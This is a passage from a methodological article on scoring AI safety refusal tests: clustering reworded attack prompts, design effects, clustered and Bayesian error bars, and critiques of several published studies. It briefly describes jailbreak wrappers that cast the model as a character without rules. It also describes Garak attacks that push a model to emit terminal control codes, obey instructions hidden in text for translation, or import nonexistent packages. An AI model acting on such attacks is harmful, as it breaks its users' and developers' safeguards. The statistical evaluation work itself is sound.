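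Many attack prompts consist of a short request inside a long wrapper, such as a story in which the model plays a character without rules. Suppose each wrapper has 90 words and each request has 10, with no repeated words and no chance overlaps. Two prompts with the same wrapper and different requests share 90 of their 100 words, so an encoder that counts words gives them a cosine similarity of 0.90. Two prompts with the same request in different wrappers get 0.10. Clustering the whole text would therefore group the prompts by wrapper.

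If the score counts kinds of request, the tester should remove the wrapper from each prompt and embed only the request. Grouping by wrapper makes more sense if the purpose is to learn which wrappers work. A tester who needs both can give each prompt two labels.

Shorter shared phrases cause a milder version of the problem. Golchin and Wetter warn that many prompts in safety sets begin with the same words, which can raise all the similarity scores so much that they no longer distinguish the prompts. Encoders also cut off long inputs. Golchin and Wetter set the limit at 512 tokens (words or word fragments), so a request after a wrapper longer than that would not have affected the embedding.

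Writing style can also affect the groups. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) clustered prompts from five safety benchmarks in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks and more than 700 in the other two. The researchers treat this difference as a possible confound, since a short question and a long scenario may get different embeddings even when both are requests for the same thing.

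### Choosing an encoder

The simplest encoders count words. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in a prompt by the logarithm of the total number of prompts divided by the number that contain the word. This gives common words little weight. In a set of 200 prompts, the count of a word found in all of them is multiplied by log 1, which is zero, and the count of a word found in 40 is multiplied by log 5, or about 1.6. TF-IDF is fast, and a tester can see which words produced a match, but it treats synonyms as unrelated.

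Small sentence encoders are neural networks trained to match sentences by meaning. MiniLM is the usual choice in this field. Golchin and Wetter, Bennion and colleagues, Anonto and colleagues, and Llewellyn and colleagues all used it, so a weakness in it could affect much of the published evidence.

Larger embedding models take more computing power but may distinguish meanings more finely. Kour and colleagues chose gte-large, which led a public ranking of embedding models in 2023. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that specialised subjects may need their own encoders, which could matter for prompts about chemistry or computer security.

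Prompts on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings, so a high similarity from any of these encoders does not establish that two prompts make the same request. *OpenSafeIntent*, for example, contains sets of three parallel prompts on one topic, the first with a benign intent, the second ambiguous and the third malicious. An encoder may well place all three close together, although a model should answer the first and refuse the last. A tester should therefore cluster harmful and harmless prompts separately, and repeat the clustering with a second encoder to see whether the score changes.

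### Four ways to form clusters

Threshold linking, the easiest method to explain, links every pair of prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Two prompts are in the same cluster if they are linked directly or through other prompts. The rule that grouped the questions about Python and weeds worked this way.

Its weakness is chaining, in which a series of similar pairs brings dissimilar prompts into the same group. Suppose the similarity is 0.86 between prompts A and B, 0.86 between B and C, and only 0.70 between A and C. A threshold of 0.85 links A to B and B to C, so all three end up in one group even though the similarity between A and C is well below the threshold. A might ask for an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords, B for an email in a bank's name that asks customers to confirm their details, and C for a bank's routine reminder to update an address. Longer chains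 can join prompts that have almost nothing in common.

A single prompt can also merge two large clusters. In the invented test, a prompt about forging a prescription for a lethal drug might connect the 40 prescription prompts to the 10 poisoning prompts. X refuses 39 of those 50, or 78%. Its cluster-level rate would rise from 65.5% to 71.4% because its worst cluster would be combined with a better one.

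Agglomerative clustering can prevent this. It starts with every prompt in a cluster of its own, merges the two most similar clusters, and repeats until no two clusters are similar enough or a chosen number remains. The outcome depends on the linkage, which is the rule for measuring similarity between clusters:

- Single linkage uses the most similar pair of prompts, one from each cluster, and gives the same result as threshold linking, chains included.
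- Complete linkage uses the least similar pair, so every pair within a finished cluster meets the threshold.
- Average linkage uses the mean over all pairs.

At a threshold of 0.85, complete and average linkage would both merge A and B in the example and leave C out, because the lowest similarity between C and the other two is 0.70 and the average is 0.78. But B is equally similar to A and C, so the program could have merged B and C first and left A out. Ties like this can make the clusters depend on the order of the prompts in the file.

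Kour and colleagues prefer an agglomerative method that merges clusters only while their average similarity is above 0.8. They call the rule complete linkage, but their formula averages over all pairs. Someone who repeated the analysis with actual complete linkage would get tighter clusters than theirs.

In k-means, the tester chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The program places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Different starting positions can lead to different clusters. The method also tends to divide large, spread-out groups and combine small ones. Even with k set to 5, the correct number, it might split the 120 phishing prompts into two clusters of 60 and put the tracking and poisoning prompts in one cluster. X's cluster-level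 rate would then be 78.0%.

Density-based methods form clusters from crowded regions. In DBSCAN, the tester chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and any prompt with at least that many others within the radius is a core prompt. Core prompts within the radius of each other share a cluster. Other prompts join a cluster if they are within the radius of one of its core prompts, and the rest stay unassigned. HDBSCAN, the version that Kour and colleagues used, covers all radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. A lone prompt between two clusters is less likely to join them under density-based methods, because it needs enough close neighbours to be a core prompt.

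Average or complete linkage is usually the safest of these methods for scoring. Both limit chaining and assign every prompt to a cluster, and the tester can set a similarity threshold without knowing how many requests the test contains.

### Prompts that fit no cluster

Any grouping method may leave some prompts alone or unassigned, and software often labels these as outliers. Kour and colleagues discard clusters with fewer than ten prompts. This makes sense when an analyst is looking for a few clear patterns of weakness and doesn't need to account for every prompt. When the clusters are used to calculate a score, however, discarding prompts can change which model looks safer.

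The tracking and poisoning clusters in the invented test have ten prompts each, so they would just meet a minimum cluster size of ten. If the minimum were eleven, all 20 prompts would be unassigned, and the result would depend on what the tester did with them.

| Treatment of the 20 prompts | Clusters | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the two original clusters | 5 | 65.5% | 83.0% |
| Drop them | 3 | 85.8% | 85.0% |
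| Put them in one leftover cluster | 4 | 73.1% | 83.8% |
| Make each one its own cluster | 23 | 41.6% | 80.7% |

Dropping the unclustered prompts puts X ahead, because X handles those prompts worst. Making each one its own cluster gives them too much weight, because it counts two requests as 20. Lowering the minimum cluster size to two and running the clustering again addresses both problems. Any prompt that still has no match is probably a distinct request and should count as a cluster of one.

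A test can consist mostly of clusters with only one prompt. In Jin and colleagues' data, 152 of the 162 clusters contain a single question. Dropping them would have left ten clusters and lowered Opus 4.5's non-compliance rate from 28.4% to zero.

### How fine the groups should be

How finely the tester groups the prompts determines what counts as one request. If the tester divides the phishing prompts by target into three clusters of 40, and X refuses 39 in each, X's cluster-level rate rises from 65.5% to 74.6%. No algorithm can determine whether phishing aimed at bank customers and phishing aimed at office staff are different requests. A practical rule is to treat two prompts as the same request if a full answer to one would also serve the person who sent the other. The tester should write the rule down first and then look for the threshold whose clusters best match it.

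Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no generally accepted similarity threshold for grouping prompts. For comparison, they took a random sample of school mathematics problems as large as each safety set. At a MiniLM similarity of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems had no match, compared with about 11% of the AdvBench prompts. AdvBench is clearly repetitive by this standard. But harmful requests may vary less in subject matter than mathematics problems do, so a threshold that rarely groups two mathematics problems could still group requests about different crimes. Golchin and Wetter chose 0.9 for their own experiments.

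Many analysts choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score instead. A prompt's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. The score is the average silhouette over all prompts, and it approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart.

The silhouette score is higher for compact, well-separated clusters, which are often broad topics. Suppose a test has four requests with two wordings each: writing a phishing email, building a fake login page, picking a lock and disabling an alarm. The distance is 0.2 between two wordings of one request, 0.3 between the two online requests or between the two burglary requests, and 0.9 between an online request and a burglary request. With one cluster per request, a prompt's average distance to the rest of its cluster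 (a) is 0.2 and its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b) is 0.3, so the score is 0.33. With one cluster for online fraud and one for burglary, a is 0.27 and b is 0.9, so the score is 0.70. A tester who maximised the silhouette would therefore merge the four requests into two topics. By convention, a prompt alone in its cluster gets a silhouette of 0, so the score also falls when a test contains many unique requests.

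Bennion and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They calculated that they needed 8,175 prompts from the five safety sets, and the silhouette score was highest with six clusters. A language model gave the clusters broad labels such as privacy, illegal weapons and criminal planning. They concluded that safety prompts fall naturally into six categories of harm. These categories may be useful for comparing what the sets cover, but a refusal score based on them would treat every form of criminal planning as one request. They had also compressed the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, which they note can distort distances, so their best silhouette score of about 0.47 partly reflects the compression.

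A clustering with a higher silhouette can be further from the grouping that people would choose. Kour and colleagues compared their clusters with the prompts' harm labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. For GPT-NeoXT, one of the five models they tested, their preferred method had a silhouette of 0.13 and an index of 0.25, while a simpler method that first discarded the failed attacks had a silhouette of 0.30 and an index of 0.06. The labels were seven broad harm classes, so this doesn't establish which method was better at recognising individual requests.

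Llewellyn and colleagues infer the number of clusters from the data, along with the score, instead of fixing it in advance. Their model relies on the encoder to determine which prompts are close, so people still need to read some of the prompts.

### Having people check the clusters

Reviewers check the clusters by reading pairs of prompts and judging whether both make the same request. They should not see the clusters or the models' answers. Some pairs should come from the same cluster and others from different clusters. The clusters may be too broad if reviewers say that two prompts from the same cluster make different requests, and too narrow if they say that prompts from different clusters make the same request.

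Simple random sampling works poorly both for pairs within clusters and for pairs from different clusters. The invented test has 8,200 pairs within clusters, and 87% of them are phishing pairs, so a random sample would contain hardly any from the tracking or poisoning clusters. The tester should draw a similar number from each cluster. Most pairs from different clusters are obviously different, such as a prompt about a burglary and one about a prescription, so the tester learns little from them. Pairs whose similarity falls just below the threshold are more useful.

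At least two people should judge every pair, and the tester should report how often they agree. Raw agreement can look high because one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs. Both answer "same" for 90 and "different" for 2, and they split on the other 8, four each way. They agree on 92%, but two people who each answer "same" 94% of the time would agree on 89% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is only 0.29. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently to handle lopsided answers, is 0.91. Because the two measures can differ so much, the tester should also publish the counts.

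*OpenSafeIntent* reports agreement (AC1) among four annotators who reviewed its finished data. They agreed perfectly that the prompts in a set shared a topic, and AC1 was 0.85 on whether the prompts sounded human. The dataset also includes four machine-written paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt. A cluster-level score depends on whether each paraphrase still makes the same request, but none of the seven reported questions covered this.

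### ParaGuard's built-in clusters

Some test sets contain clusters by design, such as ParaGuard, Anonto and colleagues' collection of 2,000 seeds and their paraphrases. A program writes five variants of each seed by changing words, shifting between formal and informal style, making keywords milder or harsher, or rewriting the whole prompt. Each variant then has to pass three checks:

- Its MiniLM similarity to the seed must be at least 0.60, to preserve the intent.
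- Its character overlap with the seed, measured as a Jaccard similarity, must be at most 0.90, to exclude trivial edits.
- Its risk score, which combines three automatic classifiers, must lie between 0.30 and 0.70. This keeps prompts that look borderline and excludes those that look clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

If every variant had passed, the collection would contain 12,000 prompts including the seeds. The published results cover 10,724, so some clusters are smaller than others. A prompt-level rate on ParaGuard therefore gives slightly more weight to seeds with more variants that passed.

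The threshold of 0.60 is lenient. Golchin and Wetter required 0.9 from a MiniLM encoder before treating two prompts as duplicates. A lower value is defensible here because the program wrote each variant as a paraphrase, so the check only has to catch failures, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject many good paraphrases that use different words. But a similarity of 0.60 doesn't guarantee the same intent. The check compares each variant only with its seed, so two variants that both have a similarity of 0.60 to the seed could in principle have a similarity as low as 2 × 0.60² − 1 = −0.28 to each other. Real paraphrases are unlikely to come near that limit, but the procedure doesn't exclude pairs of variants that are very different from each other.

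Making a keyword harsher can also change what a prompt asks for. If it does, a model that answers the seed and refuses the variant may be right both times, but it will look inconsistent. Anonto and colleagues describe one subset of 436 prompts, about 4% of the total, as similar on the surface but with "semantic drift". They don't report any human check of intent, so the share of variants that changed the request is unknown. Reviewers could estimate it by reading a few hundred pairs of seeds and variants, with extra pairs from just above 0.60.

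## Computing uncertainty when prompts are related

Model X refused 174 of the 200 prompts in the invented test, but a different set of 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a refusal rate p from N unrelated prompts, it is √(p(1 − p) / N), or 2.4 percentage points for X's 87.0%. Testers usually use it to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, or from 82.3% to 91.7% for X. If the assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. One assumption is that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true for different wordings of the same request.

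### How much information related prompts carry

If a model refuses one wording of a request, it will probably refuse another, so the second result adds little information. A test with 40 requests and five wordings of each produces 200 labels. In the extreme case, the model treats all five wordings of a request alike, and the tester has only 40 separate results.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, describes how close a test is to that extreme. It is 1 if the outcomes within a cluster are always identical and 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters. For clusters of m prompts each, the variance of the average is larger than for unrelated prompts by a factor called the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

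design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The formula follows from the variance of a sum, which includes the variance of every outcome and the covariance of every pair. Each prompt contributes its own variance, σ², plus a covariance of ρσ² with each of the other m − 1 prompts in its cluster. Prompts in different clusters have no covariance. The total for N prompts is therefore Nσ²(1 + ρ(m − 1)), compared with Nσ² for unrelated prompts.

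With 40 clusters of five prompts and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The effective sample size is 200 / 3, or about 67, and the standard error is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as large as that from a formula that treats the prompts as independent.

Adding more wordings of the same requests helps little. Ten wordings of each of the 40 requests would double the test to 400 prompts but raise the effective sample size only from 67 to 73, and no number of wordings could raise it above 40 / 0.5 = 80. Adding five wordings each of 40 new requests instead would double the effective sample size to 133.

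Uneven cluster sizes increase the design effect. The average cluster in the invented test has 40 prompts, but the average prompt shares its cluster with 82 others, because most prompts are about phishing. When clusters differ in size, 82 replaces m − 1 in the formula. If ρ were 0.5 here too, the design effect would be 42, and the 200 prompts would provide less information than five unrelated ones.

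### Clustered standard errors

A tester doesn't know ρ in advance but can estimate its effect from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences, for language-model tests whose questions come in groups. The calculation starts with the naive variance and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster. The term is positive if both outcomes are on the same side of the overall average and negative if they are on opposite sides.

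There is a shorter way to get practically the same number. For each cluster, the tester subtracts the refusals expected at the overall rate from the actual refusals, squares the difference, and adds up the squares. The standard error is the square root of this total divided by N. For X, whose overall rate is 87.0%, the calculation is:

| Cluster | Refusals | Expected at 87% | Difference | Squared |
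|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: phishing | 117 | 104.4 | 12.6 | 158.8 |
| B: forgery | 36 | 34.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| C: burglary | 14 | 17.4 | −3.4 | 11.6 |
| D: tracking | 4 | 8.7 | −4.7 | 22.1 |
| E: poisoning | 3 | 8.7 | −5.7 | 32.5 |

The squares add up to 226.3, so the standard error is √226.3 / 200 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points instead of 2.4. The variance is ten times the naive value, so the effective sample size is about 20.

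In an early demonstration of the method on language models, Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three general tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. Dividing the number of questions by the squared ratio gives effective sample sizes of about 1,030 for DROP, 700 for MGSM and 2,900 for RACE-H. MGSM is the most similar to a safety test with translated prompts, but none of the three measures refusals.

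### Too few clusters

A 95% interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors around X's rate runs from 72.3% to 101.7%, but a refusal rate can't exceed 100%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent quantities follows a bell curve. Here those quantities are the clusters, and there are only five. The phishing cluster contributes 70% of the squared total. It also makes up 60% of the overall rate the formula compares it to, so its difference from that rate looks smaller than it would against an outside standard.

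The result for Y is even less believable. Y's rates in the five clusters are all between 80% and 85%, and its clustered standard error is only 0.45 points, compared with a naive value of 2.6. Taken literally, this means 200 prompts gave as much information as 6,400 unrelated ones. Five rates can easily be that similar by coincidence, and when they are, the formula gives a standard error that is too small.

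*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, cites the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller's rule of thumb of using about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, statistical tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Simulations can check such intervals because the researcher knows the true rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true rates at random for each experiment and generated 200 artificial data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in clusters, the ordinary and the clustered intervals both contained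 the true rate too rarely in small data sets. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every size.

### Giving each cluster its own rate

In the model that Bowyer and colleagues used for clustered questions, each cluster has its own success rate. These rates follow a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall success rate and d controls how much the cluster rates vary around it. The number of successes in a cluster follows a binomial distribution given the cluster's rate, and averaging over the possible rates gives a Beta-Binomial distribution. The intra-cluster correlation is 1 / (d + 1), so d = 1 corresponds to the ρ of 0.5 in the earlier example.

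A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before the results are known. Here every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and d follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. Importance sampling draws thousands of pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed results given those values. The middle 95% of the weighted θ values form a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

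For X, this model gives an average of about 63% and an interval from roughly 37% to 84%. The interval is very wide because five requests with rates between 30% and 97.5% are weak evidence of how X would handle a sixth. The estimate is close to the cluster-level rate of 65.5% and far from the prompt-level rate of 87.0% because θ is the average over requests. A tester who reports 87.0% therefore can't use this interval as the error bar for that figure.

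The Bayesian method had good coverage in the simulations partly because the data came from the same model and priors that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tested it on data from other distributions. Its coverage was then generally no worse than that of intervals based on the central limit theorem, and often better, especially in small data sets.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework can include more levels than the Beta-Binomial model, such as repeated responses within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. It is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per test.

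The framework relies on partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small. The Beta-Binomial model does this too. If θ is 63% and d is 2, the overall rate counts as much as two extra prompts in each cluster. X's estimated rate on the ten poisoning prompts rises from 30% to (3 + 2 × 0.63) / 12 = 35.5%, while its estimated rate on the 120 phishing prompts falls only from 97.5% to 96.9%.

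In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average was close to the reasoning result because most questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate was exactly midway between the coding and reasoning results, so it was equivalent to a cluster-level rate.

With so few groups, the prior can strongly affect the interval. The example models log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and its prior gives a probability of about 95% that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2. X's five clusters have a standard deviation of about 1.9 on that scale, so a tester who copied the prior would pull the clusters' estimated rates much too close together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend first simulating data from the prior to check whether the results are plausible.

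*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses the same software to compare hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times from random draws of whole clusters. The bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. In a test of AI agents, its estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's.

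*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a package for small tests that deliberately uses frequentist rather than Bayesian methods, although the paper acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian side. It considers reporting no error bars, which is still common in the field, a much greater risk than the choice between the two approaches.

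### Several responses to one prompt

Models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Sampling several responses per prompt adds a level to the data, with responses grouped by prompt and prompts grouped by cluster.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this variation with 876 harmful prompts and four models that are small by current standards (7 to 12 billion parameters). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, a setting with a lot of randomness, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts received more than one label in five attempts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the share was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Small numerical differences in the hardware probably explain part of this, and inconsistent judging explains another part.

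Five responses to each of 200 prompts do not give 1,000 independent results. Miller warns against calculating a standard error from all the responses together and advises averaging the responses to each prompt first. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this before comparing full test runs with shortened ones. Luettgau and colleagues prefer to keep the individual responses and model them as a separate level, because averaging hides how much responses to the same prompt vary. A clustered standard error accounts for both repeated responses and different wordings if each request is one cluster, because all responses to all wordings of the request then contribute to one sum.

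How much it helps to sample more responses per question depends on where the variation comes from. In one of Miller's examples, the questions are unrelated and their true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sampling two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

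With clusters, the limit is tighter. For K clusters, m prompts per cluster and R responses per prompt, the variance of the average is

σ²(cluster) / K + σ²(prompt) / Km + σ²(response) / KmR

In the test with 40 requests, five wordings each, ρ = 0.5 and an overall rate of 87%, one response per prompt gives a standard error of 4.1 points. If the half of the variance that lies within clusters comes equally from the wording and from randomness in the responses, collecting ten responses per prompt reduces the standard error only to 4.0 points. Doubling the number of requests, still with one response per prompt, reduces it to 2.9 points.

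Larsen's error bars show how easily a tester can account for one level and miss another. Larsen removed exact copies and prompts with nearly identical spelling, then treated the remaining 876 prompts as independent. These included 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, but Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 when they compared meanings. Larsen's interval of 16.0% to 21.1% for the share of prompts on which Gemma 3 changed its label in any of 20 attempts is therefore probably too narrow.

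### When to adjust at all

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that, for an average, the need for clustered standard errors depends on how the researcher sampled the data. The paper calls it a misconception that correlation within clusters, such as similar prompts drawing similar responses, is enough to require the adjustment.

Abadie and colleagues' simplest example is a random sample from a population with clusters, such as regions. Outcomes may be correlated within regions, but the ordinary standard error is correct if the researcher drew each person separately at random. Clustered standard errors would make the interval wider than necessary, possibly much wider. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that the adjustment is justified when some of the population's clusters are missing from the sample.

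The same distinction applies to refusal tests. If the 200 prompts are a random sample of a company's traffic, another sample would also contain about 60% phishing prompts, so the naive standard error of 2.4 points is right. But if the company samples whole conversations or users and keeps several prompts from each, it has to cluster the standard error by conversation or user.

In a typical safety test, by contrast, developers pick some requests out of many possible ones and write several wordings of each. Another team might have chosen fraud and arson instead of burglary and poisoning. If the score is meant to describe harmful requests in general and there are enough clusters, the clustered standard error is the appropriate one.

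In a third case, the tester cares only about these five requests, perhaps because a policy names exactly these five. Another test would use new wordings of the same requests. Differences between the requests therefore add no uncertainty, so the calculation uses only the variation within each cluster.

| How the tester chose the prompts | Standard error of X's 87.0% | Standard error of X's 65.5% |
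|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts at random from real traffic | 2.4 | n/a |
| Some requests out of many, with several wordings of each | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| All relevant requests, with several wordings of each | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The 13.3 points for the cluster-level rate are the standard deviation of the five cluster rates (29.8 points) divided by √5. The 4.8 points come from summing pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ over the clusters, taking the square root, and dividing by five.

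If the test covers a large part of the list, the right standard error is between the ordinary and clustered ones. Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with the effect of college attendance on earnings in a sample of 2.6 million Americans in 52 clusters: the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. The clustered standard error was more than 20 times the ordinary one. A method that accounted for the sample covering all 52 clusters gave a standard error about three times the ordinary one.

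A tester can't determine from the labels which row of the table applies. Abadie and colleagues point out that the data contain no information about what share of the existing clusters was sampled, so the tester has to get that from another source. Their theory also assumes many clusters that are not too unequal in size, but the invented test has five, and the largest is 12 times the size of the smallest.

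Miller assumes that a test's questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population. For a safety test, that population consists of the kind of requests its writers would think of, because nobody draws harmful requests at random from a list of all possible ones. No standard error accounts for requests the writers would never have considered.

### Estimating the clusters and the score together

All the methods so far take the clusters as given. Llewellyn and colleagues instead use their own Bayesian model to estimate the clusters and the score together.

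The paper's evidence that all fifteen sets of test prompts contain some grouping comes from the Hopkins statistic. A program picks some of the prompts' embeddings and generates an equal number of random points in the same space. It measures the distance from each random point to the nearest embedding, and from each chosen embedding to the nearest other embedding. The statistic is the sum of the distances from the random points divided by the sum of all the distances. It is about 0.5 if the embeddings are scattered at random and approaches 1 if they are bunched together.

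Every set scored above 0.6. The three from HarmBench scored between 0.609 and 0.662, and four from Garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models, scored between 0.726 and 0.880. These values don't measure how many prompts repeat the same request. GSM8K, a large set of school mathematics problems, scored 0.707, higher than any of the HarmBench sets, although Golchin and Wetter found that few school mathematics problems closely match one another. Embeddings of ordinary text take up only part of the available space, which can raise the statistic even without near-duplicates.

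The model itself works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior. For n prompts, S is one more than a draw from a binomial distribution with 50n trials and a probability of 0.01, up to a maximum of n. On average, there is about one cluster for every two prompts.
2. Divide the prompts into S clusters by agglomerative clustering on the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Each value of S leads to exactly one division.
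3. Assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability. Before the results, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After a successes and b failures in the cluster, the probability follows a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution, and the program draws a value from it.
4. Average the drawn probabilities, with equal weight for each cluster.
5. Weight this average by how probable the observed results are under the division into S clusters.

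The program repeats these steps 10,000 times. The corrected rate is the weighted mean of the resulting averages, and their spread gives the credible interval. A division of the prompts into clusters gets more weight when prompts in the same cluster have similar results.

Llewellyn and colleagues applied the model to four Garak tests with 36 to 64 prompts each. The attacks are meant to make a language model output control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal (AnsiRaw), drift into other text when told to repeat a word forever, obey an instruction hidden in a text for translation, or write JavaScript code that imports nonexistent packages. The researchers ran each test 25 times on each of two small models without safety training, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. The outcomes are attack success rates, and none of the tests measures refusals of ordinary harmful requests.

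The correction made the largest difference on AnsiRaw. Mamba's attack success rate fell from 0.31 to 0.26 and Pythia's rose from 0.21 to 0.24, so the gap between them shrank from ten percentage points to two. With hand-labelled clusters, the order reversed, with Mamba at 0.20 and Pythia at 0.23. A version of the correction that used a word-counting encoder gave 0.25 for Mamba and 0.24 for Pythia. On the other three tests, the corrected rates were within three percentage points of the originals.

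The model's mean absolute errors in predicting the results of held-out prompts were also 4% to 73% smaller than those of models without clusters. This shows that prompts in the same cluster help predict one another. The errors are for individual prompts, so they don't show that the corrected overall rate is closer to the truth. The researchers divided the data so that each part contained prompts from the same hand-labelled clusters. The held-out prompts were therefore mostly new versions of known requests, and the improvement might be much smaller for requests of a new kind.

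They also conclude that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This calculation divides the number of prompts by the number of clusters, so it counts each cluster as one sample. By the design-effect formula, that is correct only if ρ = 1. In the example with 40 clusters of five and ρ = 0.5, the calculation would give an overstatement of 5, while the design effect is 3.

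### Why some corrected intervals are narrower

Several of the corrected intervals are narrower than the naive ones, although correcting for related prompts should usually widen an interval. Mamba's interval on AnsiRaw narrowed from 0.22–0.40 to 0.24–0.28, and Pythia's narrowed from 0.13–0.28 to one that rounds to 0.24 at both ends.

The paper doesn't explain this, but the algorithm in its appendix suggests a reason. Each draw averages the success probabilities of the clusters found in the test, so the interval reflects uncertainty about those probabilities and about the number of clusters. However much those clusters differ, the interval doesn't account for the chance that another test would contain other clusters with other probabilities. This corresponds to the third row of the table above, where the test contains all the relevant requests.

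With the five clusters fixed, the method of Llewellyn and colleagues gives X a cluster-level rate of 65.6%, with an interval from about 57% to 74%. The Beta-Binomial model of Bowyer and colleagues gives a similar rate, 63%, but a wider interval, from 37% to 84%, because it treats the five requests as a sample from a larger population. Collecting hundreds of responses to every prompt would shrink the width of the first interval toward zero, but the second would remain wide until the test included more requests.

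The published intervals may also have numerical problems. For Mamba on AnsiRaw, the comparison model that treats each test as a single cluster has an interval that rounds to 0.31 at both ends. With 25 responses to each of 58 prompts, that interval should be about 0.29 to 0.33. Some of the reported prediction errors are also larger than 25, which doesn't fit 25 responses per prompt, and the paper doesn't state their unit.

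The prior on the number of clusters is another possible cause. For 58 prompts, it puts about 95% of its weight between 20 and 40 clusters, though Llewellyn and colleagues describe it as relatively diffuse. If the true number is much lower, almost none of the 10,000 draws will come near it. The overstatement of 5.6 in a test of 36 prompts would require six or seven clusters, and only about ten draws would have seven or fewer. In the larger tests, the expected number of comparable draws is below one. An interval that depends on so few draws can be too narrow by chance. Llewellyn and colleagues report that their results hold under other diffuse priors and change only under particularly informative ones.

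### Whether one rate fits a whole cluster

The third step of the model assumes that the model under test is equally likely to fail on every prompt in a cluster. Test authors often write paraphrases because this may be false, so the assumption is worth checking. The check requires more than one response per prompt. If X refuses three of ten poisoning prompts when each is asked once, each prompt may have a 30% chance of refusal, or X may always refuse those three and never the other seven.

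Suppose the tester therefore samples ten responses to each poisoning prompt, and the prompts get 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 refusals. The average refusal rate is still 30%. If all ten prompts had the same rate, the number of refusals per prompt would have a variance of about 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The squared differences from the average of 3 refusals add up to 124, which divided by 2.1 gives 59. With a shared rate, this result would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the prompts clearly have different rates. The tester can run the same test on every cluster, but should expect a false alarm in about one in 20 clusters whose prompts do share a rate.

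The assumption may fail in practice. In the published results for the translation attack, grouping Mamba's prompts by hand reduced the prediction error by only 16% compared with putting them all in one cluster. Unless most of that error came from randomness between runs, the prompts that people judged to be alike still had quite different success rates. Llewellyn and colleagues acknowledge that a future version could let the rates vary within a cluster.

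Assuming that all prompts in a cluster have the same rate mainly affects the error bars on the cluster-level rate. If ten wordings of a request have different rates, 25 responses to each give good estimates for those ten, but the average for the request still depends on which ten the tester happened to write. A model with a single rate per cluster treats the 250 responses as independent trials and makes the interval too narrow. Adding a level for prompts between the cluster and the responses corrects the interval, and the framework of Luettgau and colleagues allows this.

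## How the embedding and the clustering change the reported rate

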